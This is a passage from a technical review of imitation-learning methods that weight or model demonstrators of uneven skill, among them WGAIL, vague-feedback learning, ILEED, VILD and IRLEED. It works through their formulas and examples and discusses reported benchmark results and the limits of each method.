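*Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced WGAIL, or weighted GAIL, which derives weights from GAIL's own discriminator and policy, with no scores or rankings. The goal is to imitate a policy that improves on the pooled demonstrators without straying far from them. This requires the weight w = exp(A/c), where A is an action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the demonstrators' average behaviour in that state, and c is a constant that limits how far the new policy may depart from theirs.

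Nobody has measured the advantage, so they make two substitutions. They take A to be the logarithm of π(a|s), the probability with which the pooled demonstrators choose the action. Then π(a|s) = exp(A) = w^c. They also assume that the discriminator is as good as it can be. In that case its output, the probability that a pair came from the learner, is

D = π_θ / (π_θ + w·π) = π_θ / (π_θ + w^(c+1))

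where π_θ is the probability that the learner gives to the action. Solving for the weight gives

w = [(1/D − 1)·π_θ]^(1/(c+1))

With c = 1 and π_θ = 0.5, a pair with D = 0.2, which the discriminator confidently assigns to the demonstrators, has a weight of 1.41, while a pair with D = 0.8 has a weight of 0.35.

The first substitution equates common actions with good ones, so a bad habit shared by all the demonstrators would get a high weight. Wang and colleagues defend it by arguing that good demonstrations resemble one another, while mistakes tend to differ. When they varied the share of optimal data on Ant, WGAIL failed at zero and one eighth but clearly beat GAIL at a quarter and a half, so it does not strictly need most of the data to be optimal.

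The second assumption is also doubtful. GAIL has to keep its discriminator and policy in balance, so the discriminator is rarely optimal. Wang and colleagues rely on the discriminator's tendency to overpower the policy early in training, and they stop updating the weights after that stage. Pan and colleagues blame the failure of this assumption for WGAIL's poor results in their 2026 comparison, where it scored 1744 on Ant, only somewhat better than plain GAIL.

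In Wang and colleagues' own tests, the weights did track quality. When the data came from three versions of a policy, the average weights on Ant were 0.007 for the weakest, 0.141 for the middle one and 0.587 for the strongest. With the better of two datasets, the simulated Ant ran 182 units under WGAIL and 114 under GAIL. With the worse dataset, WGAIL did less well than GAIL on Walker2d, and on five Atari games it usually improved little on GAIL.

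*Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) gives a reason to weight pairs by advantage. If the extra data come from demonstrators who are very good but not experts, weighting pairs by their resemblance to expert data gives them all small weights and wastes them, whereas weighting by advantage uses them. The same objection applies to Wu and colleagues' confidence score, which estimates how likely a pair is to have come from the best policy and so gives little weight to pairs from the second-best one.

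In *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue that learning the weights and the policy together, as WGAIL and CAIL do, can be unstable. They instead repair the demonstrations before imitation starts. They train a diffusion model, a program that learns to remove noise, on a small set of optimal demonstrations, then add noise to the imperfect ones and use the model to clean them. Someone still has to judge which demonstrations are optimal, and if that set shows only one good style, the cleaning may change demonstrations in other good styles to resemble it.

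### Raters who notice only large differences

A rater may be able to tell an expert from a novice but not two novices from each other. *Imitation Learning from Vague Feedback* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) works out what such a rater can contribute. The rater sees two recordings drawn at random from a pool in which a share α comes from experts. If exactly one is an expert's, the rater puts it on the "better" pile and the other on the "worse" pile. If both or neither are experts', the rater cannot choose, and the two are split between the piles at random.

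An expert's recording reaches the better pile unless both recordings come from non-experts, so the better pile has an expert share of 1 − (1 − α)² = 2α − α². The worse pile has an expert recording only when both come from experts, so its share is α². With α = 0.3, the shares are 51% and 9%. Neither pile is pure, but the two mixtures give two equations for two unknown distributions, and solving them for the experts' gives

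p_exp = [(1 + α)/2α]·p₊ − [(1 − α)/2α]·p₋

where p₊ and p₋ are the distributions in the better and worse piles. For α = 0.3 the formula takes 2.17 times the better pile and subtracts 1.17 times the worse one. The expert share is then 2.17 × 0.51 − 1.17 × 0.09 = 1, and the non-experts cancel. Subtracting data tends to make a discriminator overfit, so Cai and colleagues use the same device as IC-GAIL and mix the worse pile into the learner's side instead.

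If α is unknown, it can be estimated from the largest share of the better pile that could have the same distribution as the worse pile. That share equals (1 − α)/(1 + α), which can be solved for α. This works only if neither group's behaviour contains the other's as a component. If novices sometimes did everything that experts do, in the same proportions, the data would fit several values of α equally well.

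Cai and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots with 100 recordings each. These are the returns on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, for three values of α:

| Method | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL on expert data only | 1195 | 1150 | 1179 |
| Vague feedback, α known | 923 | 1109 | 1176 |
| Vague feedback, α estimated | 893 | 1086 | 1171 |
| CAIL, with 5% of recordings labelled | 729 | 727 | 1024 |
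| GAIL on the better pile | 862 | 664 | 834 |

CAIL did better on Hopper, a one-legged robot, where it reached 3613 at α = 0.5 against 3369 for vague feedback with α known.

The comparison assumes a rater who never errs when the difference is large. Cai and colleagues built the two piles by sampling from recordings whose origin they knew, so the sorting was perfect. Their robustness test varied the value of α supplied to the method by up to 5%, but did not test sorting errors. A rater who mistook an expert's unfamiliar style for incompetence would keep putting that expert's recordings in the worse pile. Since the method subtracts that pile, it would train the learner to avoid that style.

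### More than one number per demonstration

A demonstrator may do one part of a task well and another part badly, so several successors weight units smaller than a whole recording. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026) weights each subtask within a demonstration separately, according to whether the demonstrator performed it correctly. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) trains a model on people's retries to estimate how well a task is going, and uses the estimates to give less weight to stretches where something went wrong. *SARM* (2025) weights individual actions using a reward model that takes video of the robot as input.

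*Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations with Evolving Rewards* (Islam, Debnath and colleagues, 2026) tested decision-level weights with 244 students as the demonstrators. The students used a program that teaches probability, and for ten of the problems each student chose whether to solve it alone, work with the program or read a worked example. The learner had to predict those choices in a later semester, and the weighted method outperformed every method it was compared with.

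In such a setting, a test can replace the rater, but tests have biases too. Islam and colleagues picked their expert students by learning gain, including anyone who started in the top group and stayed there. Some of these students may have done well because they already knew the material, regardless of the choices they made.

The right weight for a demonstration also depends on the learner's body, because a robot may be unable to execute a motion that a human performs well. A human rater who scored only the demonstrator's skill would miss this. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) reduces the influence of motions that the robot cannot execute, without using confidence labels.

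Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, object to scoring demonstrations with any single number. They argue that a score can rank two recordings but gives little information about what went wrong, what should come next or how to correct the movement. In one of their tasks, a simulated arm must push two blocks into two target zones, and there are several good ways to do it. A low score doesn't show whether the arm chose the wrong block or pushed the right one badly.

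They therefore attach a short description to each state-action pair, covering progress on the task, whether the action is good and how the movement should change. A small language model learns to produce these descriptions from the state and the action. The policy then trains on expert demonstrations with an added penalty that is large when the policy's action would make the expert's description unlikely. The weaker demonstrations teach the language model what bad actions look like.

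To isolate the value of the words, Yang and colleagues also ran versions that reduced each description to one reward number or to three category labels. These are the success rates on two tasks, averaged over five runs:

| Training signal | Pushing two blocks | Putting a lid on a box |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning alone | 34.4% | 54.8% |
| One number | 38.8% | 63.6% |
| Three categories | 40.4% | 82.0% |
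| Full description | 47.2% | 80.4% |

On the box task, three categories did as well as sentences, so most of the gain there came from separating the kinds of error. Whole sentences helped more with the blocks. The benefit was smaller for diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise. On the box task, their score rose only from 64.8% to 69.2%.

The descriptions came from rules that Yang and colleagues wrote for each task, based on quantities such as the distance to an object and the state of the gripper. The rules define what counts as progress, so any bias in them reaches the policy through the descriptions. Yang and colleagues also tried a source that takes less work, o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. Its descriptions matched those from the rules 51.8% of the time for progress and only 18.8% for movement. Behavioural cloning with o4-mini's descriptions succeeded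 55.2% of the time on the box task, about the same as with the rules' descriptions randomly shuffled (55.6%). Using a larger language model to learn the descriptions raised the figure to 61.6%. Stronger vision models than o4-mini now exist, and Yang and colleagues expect better spatial reasoning could close the gap.

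## Skill inferred from who did what: ILEED

Most methods that weight demonstrations by confidence need someone to judge at least part of the data. ILEED, by Beliaev and colleagues, needs only a label for who made each recording.

Some large datasets now include such labels. Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, released 134,806 recordings of two-armed robots doing 195 tasks, with an anonymous ID for each teleoperator. A policy that takes the ID as an extra input can copy a chosen operator's style, but someone still has to know which operator to choose, which ILEED tries to infer from the recordings.

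### A skill level for each person in each state

A person may be good at washing dishes and bad at vacuuming, so ILEED lets skill vary from state to state. It describes each state s by a short list of numbers f(s), called the state embedding, which roughly means how much the state calls for each of several skills. It describes each demonstrator i by a list of the same length, ω_i, for how good that person is at each skill. The expertise level is

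ρ(s, i) = σ(⟨f(s), ω_i⟩)

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. (The letter ρ stands for skill here, not for the occupancy measure.)

Suppose a demonstrator has ω = (2, −1). In a state that calls only for the first skill, with f = (1, 0), the expertise level is σ(2) = 0.88. It is σ(−1) = 0.27 where only the second skill matters and σ(1) = 0.73 where both do. ILEED learns ω and f from the recordings, without anyone naming the skills in advance. A neural network computes f(s), so similar states can get similar embeddings even if no two people visited exactly the same state.

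The model also needs to connect skill to behaviour. Write π(a|s) for the best policy, which is unknown. If there is a fixed set A of possible actions, a demonstrator with expertise level ρ follows

π_i(a|s) = ρ·π(a|s) + (1 − ρ)/|A|

where |A| is the number of actions. In effect the person follows the best policy with probability ρ and otherwise picks an action at random. With four actions, a best policy that always takes the same one and a skill of 0.6, the person takes the right action 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time.

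For continuous actions, ILEED models the best policy as a mixture of bell curves and divides each curve's variance by the demonstrator's skill, ρ. A skill of 0.25 gives four times the variance, so the actions spread twice as widely around the same centres.

Neither version can describe a consistent mistake, such as a driver always braking late. In the first, every demonstrator's most common action in a state is the best one, however unskilled they are. In the second, every demonstrator's actions vary randomly around the best one.

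### Fitting policy and skill together

ILEED chooses the policy, the state embedding and the demonstrators' skills together, so as to maximise the log-likelihood of the recorded actions:

Σ_i Σ_(s,a) log π_i(a|s)

The inner sum runs over the state-action pairs that demonstrator i recorded. If every ρ equals 1, this is ordinary behavioural cloning.

The effect on training is easiest to see in the gradient. For discrete actions, each recorded pair pushes the policy in the same direction as in cloning, but with the weight

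w = ρ·π(a|s) / [ρ·π(a|s) + (1 − ρ)/|A|]

which is the probability that the action came from the best policy and not from random choice, going by the current estimates. Suppose there are two actions, L and R, and the current policy gives L a probability of 0.9. The weights for two people with skills of 0.8 and 0.2 are then:

| Recorded action | Skill 0.8 | Skill 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0.88 | 0.31 |
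| R | 0.44 | 0.05 |

An unexpected action by the skilled person gets more weight than an expected one by the unskilled person. ILEED is therefore a form of weighted cloning, like the methods that use confidence scores, but its weights come from each person's other recordings instead of a rater.

ILEED raises its estimate of a person's skill whenever they take an action that is more likely under the current policy than under random choice. The policy and the skill estimates therefore reinforce each other, so a bad starting point can lead to a bad solution. In one test on a simulated grid with moving obstacles, Beliaev and colleagues found that the learned policy beat the average demonstrator in 37% of trials when they trained it from a single random start, and in 84% when they kept the highest-likelihood run out of 20.

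To improve the embedding, ILEED can also be trained to predict the next state's embedding from the current one and the action. This extra task made almost no difference in the paper's simulations where each person had a single skill level.

### Consistency counts as skill

Because ρ cannot be negative, ILEED rules out label inversion, but it also cannot represent a demonstrator who does worse than chance. According to *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025), ILEED assumes that demonstrations are good if they give a consistent action in a given state, and poor if the actions vary a lot.

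In the earlier case where one person is right 95% of the time and four people with a shared bad habit are right 30% of the time, ILEED has to choose one action as the better one and model anyone who usually does the opposite as tossing a coin. If it chooses the four people's action, it has to model the good person as a coin-tosser, which lowers the log-likelihood by 0.49 for each recording she made. If it chooses her action, it has to model the other four that way, which lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.08 each, or 0.33 in total. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the right action, the one favored by the one consistent person, while a majority vote would select the one favored by the four less consistent people.

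But if the four are right only 25% of the time, the penalty for calling them random rises to 0.52. ILEED then treats their habit as the best policy and gives each of them a skill of 0.5 and the good person a skill of zero. It could also give a skill of zero to someone whose style is good but unusual.

### The scale ambiguity

Beliaev and colleagues prove that if the demonstrators behave according to the model, the true policy is among the policies that best fit the demonstrations. But other policies may fit equally well.

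Suppose Ann picks L 90% of the time. If the best policy always picks L, her skill is 0.8, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. But if the best policy also picks L 90% of the time, her skill is 1. Any combination of skill ρ and best policy π with ρ × (π(L) − 0.5) = 0.4 fits her choices equally well, so more recordings would not help determine her skill.

Now add Ben, who picks L 70% of the time. For him the product is 0.2, which leaves these possibilities, among others:

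| Best policy's probability of L | Ann's skill | Ben's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Ben is half as skilled as Ann in every row. Data from several demonstrators determines the ratios of their skills but not the skills themselves. A third person can narrow the range of possible skills only by being better than Ann. For example, if someone picked L 97% of the time, the best policy would have to pick it at least 97% of the time.

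The continuous model has the same problem. An operator whose movements have a variance of 4 could be perfectly copying a policy with a variance of 4, or copying a policy with a variance of 1 at a skill of 0.25.

This doesn't matter for a learner that always takes the most probable action, which will choose L in every row of the table, or for ranking Ann against Ben, since Ann ranks higher in every row. It does matter if the learner samples its actions, because a policy that has learned some of the demonstrators' randomness will make their mistakes. It also matters for comparisons across states. The unknown factor may differ from one state to the next, so averaging over states may reverse the order of two people who are good at different things.

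### How linked states remove the ambiguity

Beliaev and colleagues' Lemma 3.4 gives conditions under which the best policy is the only one that fits. It assumes that the state embeddings are known and that each is a weighted sum of other states' embeddings, so a person's skill in one state constrains their skill in others. The rival explanations come from multiplying everyone's skill in a state by the same factor. The last condition is that no set of factors, except one that leaves the skills unchanged, satisfies these constraints for every demonstrator. Each additional demonstrator adds constraints, so the condition is easier to meet with more people.

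They give an example with three states, three actions and two demonstrators. Each cell lists the probabilities of the three actions.

| State | Embedding | Best policy | Demonstrator 1 | Demonstrator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| B | (1, 1) | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |

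Cloning averages the two people and gets 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 in state A. ILEED finds the best policy in all three states.

To see why, suppose instead that the best policy in state A always takes the first action and demonstrator 1 has a skill of 0.7 there. This reproduces the recordings from A exactly. But in state B neither demonstrator ever takes the first action. Someone acting partly at random sometimes would, so both have a skill of 1 there. Since B's embedding is the sum of A's and C's, the two numbers in demonstrator 1's ω must have a very large sum. In state C, demonstrator 1 is only a seventh as skilled as demonstrator 2, so the second number is at most −1.79. The first must therefore be very large, which makes demonstrator 1 perfect in state A and rules out the skill of 0.7.

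The argument depends on knowing the embeddings. If B's embedding were unrelated to A's and C's, skill in B would not be evidence of skill in A, and the rival account could still be true. But ILEED learns the embeddings from the same recordings, and no theorem covers that case. The lemma also assumes that every demonstrator has some chance of visiting every state. Pan and colleagues argue that when people cover only separate parts of a task, the learned embeddings, and therefore the skill estimates, can become badly biased.

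The lemma also doesn't help if each person has the same skill level in every state. We could make the policy more random by the same amount in every state and raise everybody's skill to match, without making anyone's skill vary between states. Beliaev and colleagues used this simpler version in three of their four experiments because letting skill vary between states did not improve the results. The ambiguity is smaller in this version because only one factor is unknown for the whole task. If the best demonstrator is nearly perfect, their skill can't be raised much, so the policy can't become much more random.

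### Ten demonstrators, one of them competent

The first experiment used four small grid worlds from a collection called MiniGrid. The learner has to walk to a green square (Empty), pass through a gap in a strip of lava (Lava), avoid obstacles (Obstacles) or fetch a key and open a door (Unlock). The maximum reward is 1, less a small penalty for the number of steps. Ten artificial demonstrators followed a trained policy with some probability and otherwise acted at random. In the hardest setting one of them followed the policy 99% of the time and the other nine only 1% of the time. The mean rewards were:

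| Task | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | ILEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Lava | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Obstacles | 0.18 | −0.82 | 0.91 |
| Unlock | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.57 |

ILEED matched or beat cloning on every task, but GAIL did much better than both on Unlock. GAIL's results there were erratic, at 0.18 with five competent demonstrators and 0.01 with a spread of skill levels. Beliaev and colleagues ran GAIL only once per setting, whereas they trained cloning and ILEED 20 times and kept the run with the highest likelihood. GAIL has no comparable score for choosing among runs.

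ILEED's own formula for discrete actions generates these demonstrators, including their random choices, so the experiment shows that the fitting procedure can find one good demonstrator among ten when the model is exactly right. It does not test whether the model describes people.

Part of ILEED's advantage may also come from something other than telling demonstrators apart. When all ten demonstrators were equally skilled, following the policy 99% of the time, ILEED still scored 0.94 on Obstacles, against 0.63 for cloning. This may be because the random term absorbs actions that the network, which has only four hidden units, cannot predict.

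### Robot operators

The second experiment used recordings of six people operating a simulated robot arm, from the robomimic benchmark of Mandlekar and colleagues. The arm has to put a square nut on a rod before time runs out. The benchmark sorts the six people into "better", "okay" and "worse" pairs, with 100 recordings from each pair. Beliaev and colleagues added one skill level per person to the benchmark's own cloning method, which uses a recurrent network (a network with a memory of recent states), and averaged three training runs. The success rates, in percent, were:

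| Operators in the data | Cloning | ILEED | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 39.3 | 46.7 | 7.4 |
| Okay | 45.3 | 53.3 | 8.0 |
| Better | 66.0 | 72.7 | 6.7 |
| Worse and okay | 55.3 | 59.3 | 4.0 |
| Worse and better | 73.3 | 77.3 | 4.0 |
| Okay and better | 74.0 | 77.3 | 3.3 |
| All six | 78.0 | 78.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 61.6 | 66.4 | 4.8 |

The average gain is respectable, considering that ILEED needs nothing beyond the labels. But the gain is largest within pairs of similar people and disappears when all six operators are in the data. This is odd, because a gain that came from spotting the weaker operators should be largest where strong and weak operators are mixed. The gain also shrinks as the dataset grows from 100 to 300 recordings, so the extra term may mainly help when data are scarce. With three runs per setting and standard deviations of up to 6.8 points, some of the pattern could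 be noise.

The operators' labels are also a poor match for ILEED's idea of skill. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained cloned policies on the "better" and "worse" recordings of the same task. Matching a given success rate took 1.55 times as many "worse" recordings as "better" ones under the benchmark's 25-second limit, but only 1.11 times as many under a 100-second limit. At 100 recordings, the longer limit raised the success rate of the "worse" policies from 35% to 52%, and that of the "better" ones only from 55% to 57%. Most of the difference was speed, which the policies had learned from their demonstrators. ILEED's continuous model can represent a person's movements as more scattered than the best policy's, but not as slower.

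### Chess players

The third experiment comes closest to testing the skill estimates directly. Beliaev and colleagues took endgames with only kings and pawns from a database of about ten million human games played on the website lichess in 2019. The players had ratings between about 1000 and 2000. The researchers sorted them into five bins by rating and told ILEED which bin each move came from, but not which ratings each bin covered. The data did not include the rules of chess either.

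| Bin, from weakest to strongest | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated skill | 0.9207 | 0.9274 | 0.9298 | 0.9328 | 0.9329 |

The order is right, which would happen by chance one time in 120. But the top two bins are almost tied, and there are no error bars. Ranking five large groups is also much easier than ranking individual players, because there would be far less data on each player.

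Only the ratios between the estimates are meaningful, and the weakest bin's estimate is 98.7% of the strongest's. Beliaev and colleagues explain how close the estimates are by noting that a few percentage points of accuracy can correspond to a large difference in rating. The scale ambiguity suggests another reason. A small network that predicts moves poorly will spread its probability over many of them. If the policy is already that random, low skill has little left to explain, so every estimate ends up close to 1.

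The learned policy played poorly. By the chess program Stockfish's evaluation, its moves lost an average of 3.27 pawns each, compared with 4.00 for cloning and 12.30 for random moves. Beliaev and colleagues roughly estimate that 3% of ILEED's moves led to an unavoidable checkmate, compared with 4% for cloning and 12% for random play.

### Three specialists

Only the fourth experiment let skill vary between states. Beliaev and colleagues put Unlock, Lava and Empty one after another and created three demonstrators, each an expert in one of them. In the other two environments, a demonstrator followed the trained policy with some probability and otherwise acted at random. These are the mean rewards over the three environments:

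| Skill outside the speciality | Average demonstrator | Best demonstrator | ILEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

When the demonstrators did very poorly outside their own specialties, ILEED combined their strengths and far outperformed any of them. It still mostly failed at Unlock, where it could open one door but not the next. When all the demonstrators were good, ILEED fell short of the best one. Ordinary cloning also fell short, scoring 0.88, so the shortfall seems to come from cloning in general rather than from ILEED's skill estimates.

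The gain depends on both parts of the model. With a skill of 0.01 outside the speciality, ILEED scored 0.19 when each person had a single skill level. Without the labels for who made each recording, it scored 0.10, the same as plain cloning. The first result is expected, because the three specialists are about equally good on average, so a single number per person cannot tell them apart.

This is the best evidence that skill that varies by state can be worth modelling, but the experiment's design favours this approach. Each environment looks different from the others and has one perfect demonstrator, and the mistakes are again random. Beliaev and colleagues also say they have not yet checked how the estimated skills relate to the true ones when skill depends on the state.

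### When mistakes are not random

Later tests used demonstrators whose errors followed a pattern. In Pan and colleagues' comparison on the Ant robot, ILEED scored 1428, little better than the 1342 for plain cloning.

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, tested ILEED on the two kinds of error separately. Some of their artificial demonstrators chose actions noisily, and others pursued a slightly wrong goal. On Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, ILEED earned 1.06 times the best demonstrator's return when the demonstrators were only noisy and 0.85 times when they only had wrong goals. On Cartpole, a simpler pole-balancing task, it matched the best demonstrator even when the goals were wrong, with a ratio of 1.05. Beliaev also led the work on ILEED, and the later paper lists ILEED's assumption that demonstrators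 are noisy approximations of experts as one of the method's limitations.

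## Separating a wrong goal from an unsteady hand: VILD and IRLEED

A driver who keeps clipping the kerb may have an unsteady hand, or may care more about a short route than about her tyres. ILEED treats every fault as unsteadiness. Two other methods infer both people's skill and the reward they are pursuing. VILD, by Tangkaratt and colleagues, assumes that everyone has the right goal but some pursue it less steadily. IRLEED, by Beliaev and Pedarsani, also allows for wrong goals.

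### An intended action and an executed one

In VILD's model, demonstrator k sees the state s and picks an intended action a from the best policy. The demonstrator then executes u, which is a plus Gaussian noise, and the recording contains only u. Each demonstrator's noise has its own spread, given by the covariance C(k). This covariance represents the demonstrator's level of expertise and is small for an expert and large for an amateur.

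The simplest way to fit such a model is supervised learning, which looks for the policy and the noise levels that make the recorded actions most probable. Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2020) tested this extension of the two-coin model on four simulated robots in *Variational Imitation Learning with Diverse-quality Demonstrations*, the published version of the 2019 paper. It coped better with poor demonstrations than plain cloning did, but its performance fell sharply as training went on, and on the most complex robot it never improved on the untrained policy. They reject the approach because of compounding error, which they suspect follows from the policy overfitting the recordings.

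VILD instead infers a reward r and lets the learner practise in the environment, where it can find out what to do in states that no demonstrator entered. The reward model comes from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that behaviour becomes exponentially more probable as its total reward rises. VILD gives a recording by demonstrator k a probability proportional to

(1/Z) · Π_t P(s_(t+1) | s_t, u_t) · ∫ exp(r(s_t, a)) · N(u_t | a, C(k)) da

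P is the probability of the next state, and N is the bell curve of executed actions around the intended one. The integral runs over every action the demonstrator might have intended. Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

### What the variational bound does

Fitting this model by maximum likelihood means maximising f − g, where f comes from the integrals over intended actions and g is log Z. Computing either exactly is impractical for a robot with many joints, and Z is harder because it covers every possible trajectory. A variational method replaces such an integral with a formula containing a guess about the hidden quantities. The formula never exceeds the true value and equals it when the guess is perfect.

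For f, VILD guesses the intended action from the state, the executed action and the demonstrator's identity. For g, the guess is the learner's own policy, and improving that guess turns out to be an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with r as the reward. Training therefore alternates between four jobs:

1. Improve the estimates of what the demonstrators intended.
2. Update each demonstrator's noise level.
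3. Adjust the reward so that the intended actions earn more than the learner's actions.
4. Train the learner on the new reward.

The difference between two lower bounds is not necessarily a lower bound, so the method is exact only if both guesses are exact. Tangkaratt and colleagues expect neural networks to make the guesses accurate enough.

Suppose the reward for an action a is −a²/2, so the best action is 0, and a demonstrator executes 1. The most likely intended action is then 1/(1 + C), which is 0.91 for an expert with C = 0.1 and 0.09 for an amateur with C = 10. VILD therefore leaves the expert's action almost unchanged and replaces the amateur's with one close to the best action under the current reward. VILD also penalises large covariances, because a large enough C can account for any recorded action and learning can break down without the penalty.

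VILD also changes how often it uses each person's data when it updates the reward, a step called importance sampling. If two people recorded equal amounts and VILD estimates that one is nine times as precise as the other, it draws 90% of its samples from the more precise person. Weighting that person's samples by 0.56 and the other's by 5 would restore equal influence, but VILD caps weights at 1, so the more precise person keeps an influence of 0.5 and the other's falls to 0.1.

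### How well VILD worked

For the 2019 experiments, Tangkaratt and colleagues created ten demonstrators by adding noise to a trained policy, with a standard deviation ranging from 0.01 to 1. These are mean total rewards, and the last column gives the best of four methods that do not model quality:

| Robot | Average demonstrator | VILD | VILD without importance sampling | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
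| HalfCheetah | 1546 | 4559 | 1848 | 1244 |
| Ant | 1033 | 3719 | 1426 | 1417 |
| Walker2d | 1904 | 3470 | 2132 | 1795 |
| Humanoid | 2946 | 3781 | 4840 | 4274 |

On HalfCheetah, VILD nearly matched the noise-free policy, which earned 4624. But without importance sampling, VILD did only a little better than the average demonstrator on the first three robots. Most of the gain there seems to come from using the weak demonstrators less, and little from working out what they meant to do. Humanoid was the exception, perhaps because its amateurs were still fairly good.

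VILD ranked the ten demonstrators correctly, although its noise estimates were less accurate for the worst of them. It also did well when the noise grew over time and with the size of the action, a pattern its bell-curve noise model cannot describe exactly. In that test, VILD scored 4394 on HalfCheetah, against 2664 for the best competing method.

The 2020 paper added a test on demonstrations from real people. Crowd workers had remotely controlled a simulated robot arm, and the learner had to bring the arm to an object using about 5,000 of their state-action pairs. VILD beat every other method tested except InfoGAIL, a version of GAIL that learns several policies, and tied with the best of those policies. Picking out that policy requires the true reward, which a real user would not know. All the methods were trained for five million steps, far more than most physical robots could manage.

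VILD's weakness is that it assumes every demonstrator intends the best action. If a demonstrator has a different goal, VILD treats the difference as noise, even if she acts consistently. If most demonstrators share a wrong goal, the inferred reward will shift towards that goal. Tangkaratt and colleagues leave other ways of modelling demonstrator quality to future work.

### A biased goal and a precision

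IRLEED describes each state-action pair by a list of features f(s, a), such as speed and distance from the kerb, and the true reward is a weighted sum θ·f. Demonstrator i pursues the reward (θ + ε_i)·f, where ε_i is the person's bias. Each demonstrator then follows the Boltzmann model of noisy choice:

π_i(a|s) ∝ exp(β_i · Q_i(s, a))

Q_i is the future reward the person expects after action a, judged by their own biased goal. β_i is their precision. At β_i = 0 they act at random, and as β_i grows they come closer to always choosing the action they value most.

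Suppose the right action is worth 1 more than the wrong one. A person with no bias chooses the right action 73% of the time at a precision of 1 and 95% of the time at a precision of 3. If a bias instead makes the wrong action look better by 1, the person with a precision of 3 chooses correctly only 5% of the time. ILEED cannot represent that person, who does worse than chance.

Beliaev and Pedarsani fit θ, the biases and the precisions together by maximum likelihood. Write d_i for the average feature totals in demonstrator i's recordings minus the totals that the current model predicts for that person. The three gradients are:

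- Shared goal: ∇_θ L = Σ_i β_i d_i
- Personal bias: ∇_(ε_i) L = β_i d_i
- Precision: ∂L/∂β_i = (θ + ε_i)·d_i

If a driver goes faster than the model predicts, the speed entry of d_i is positive. The shared goal and the driver's personal bias then both shift towards valuing speed more. Precise demonstrators move the shared goal further, whether or not their goals are correct. The last gradient compares how well the person and the model do at the person's estimated goal. If the model does better, the person's precision goes down.

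### Why ordinary inverse reinforcement learning only matches the average

Setting every bias to zero and every precision to 1 turns IRLEED into ordinary maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which stops when the learner's feature totals equal those of the pooled recordings. Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, the learner's expected reward then equals the average demonstrator's. If three people contribute equal numbers of recordings and earn 100, 60 and 20, the learner earns 60. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove this equality for demonstrators who follow their model. As with pooled cloning, more data would not raise the learner's reward.

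### Why the data cannot separate the parts

In the likelihood, θ, ε_i and β_i appear only in the combination

u_i = β_i(θ + ε_i)

Any two sets of values that give the same u_i for everyone predict exactly the same behaviour. Take two drivers, and let the features be speed and safety. Suppose the recordings show that u is (3, 1) for Ann and (1, 3) for Ben, and set both precisions to 1. These explanations all fit equally well:

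| Shared goal θ | Ann's bias | Ben's bias | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | Both are a little wrong |
| (3, 1) | (0, 0) | (−2, 2) | Ann is right and Ben is too cautious |
| (0, 0) | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | The drivers have no goal in common |
| (−2, −2) | (5, 3) | (3, 5) | Drivers ought to be slow and unsafe, and both have it backwards |

More recordings would not help choose between the rows. The gradients would not help either, because the gradient for the shared goal θ is the sum of the gradients for the personal biases, so θ stops changing once the biases fit. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true θ is one of the values that maximise the likelihood, but not the only one. They warn that the model could learn a shared reward of zero and a separate reward for each demonstrator.

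To prevent this, IRLEED adds a penalty on the squared size of the biases, which the paper describes as assuming that each demonstrator's reward differs only slightly from the common one. In the table, the squared biases add up to 4, 8, 20 and 68, so the penalty selects the first row, where θ is the average of the two drivers' apparent goals. When the drivers' precisions are equal, the penalty always selects the average. That is the right answer if people's biases cancel out. If every driver undervalues safety, the average does too, and the estimated biases will all be small. If Ann is right and Ben is wrong, the estimated goal will be halfway between theirs.

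The penalty also doesn't determine how precise the demonstrators are. Multiplying every β by ten and dividing θ and every ε by ten leaves the fit unchanged but makes the penalty a hundred times smaller. The result therefore depends partly on the starting values and the length of training.

### Online and offline results

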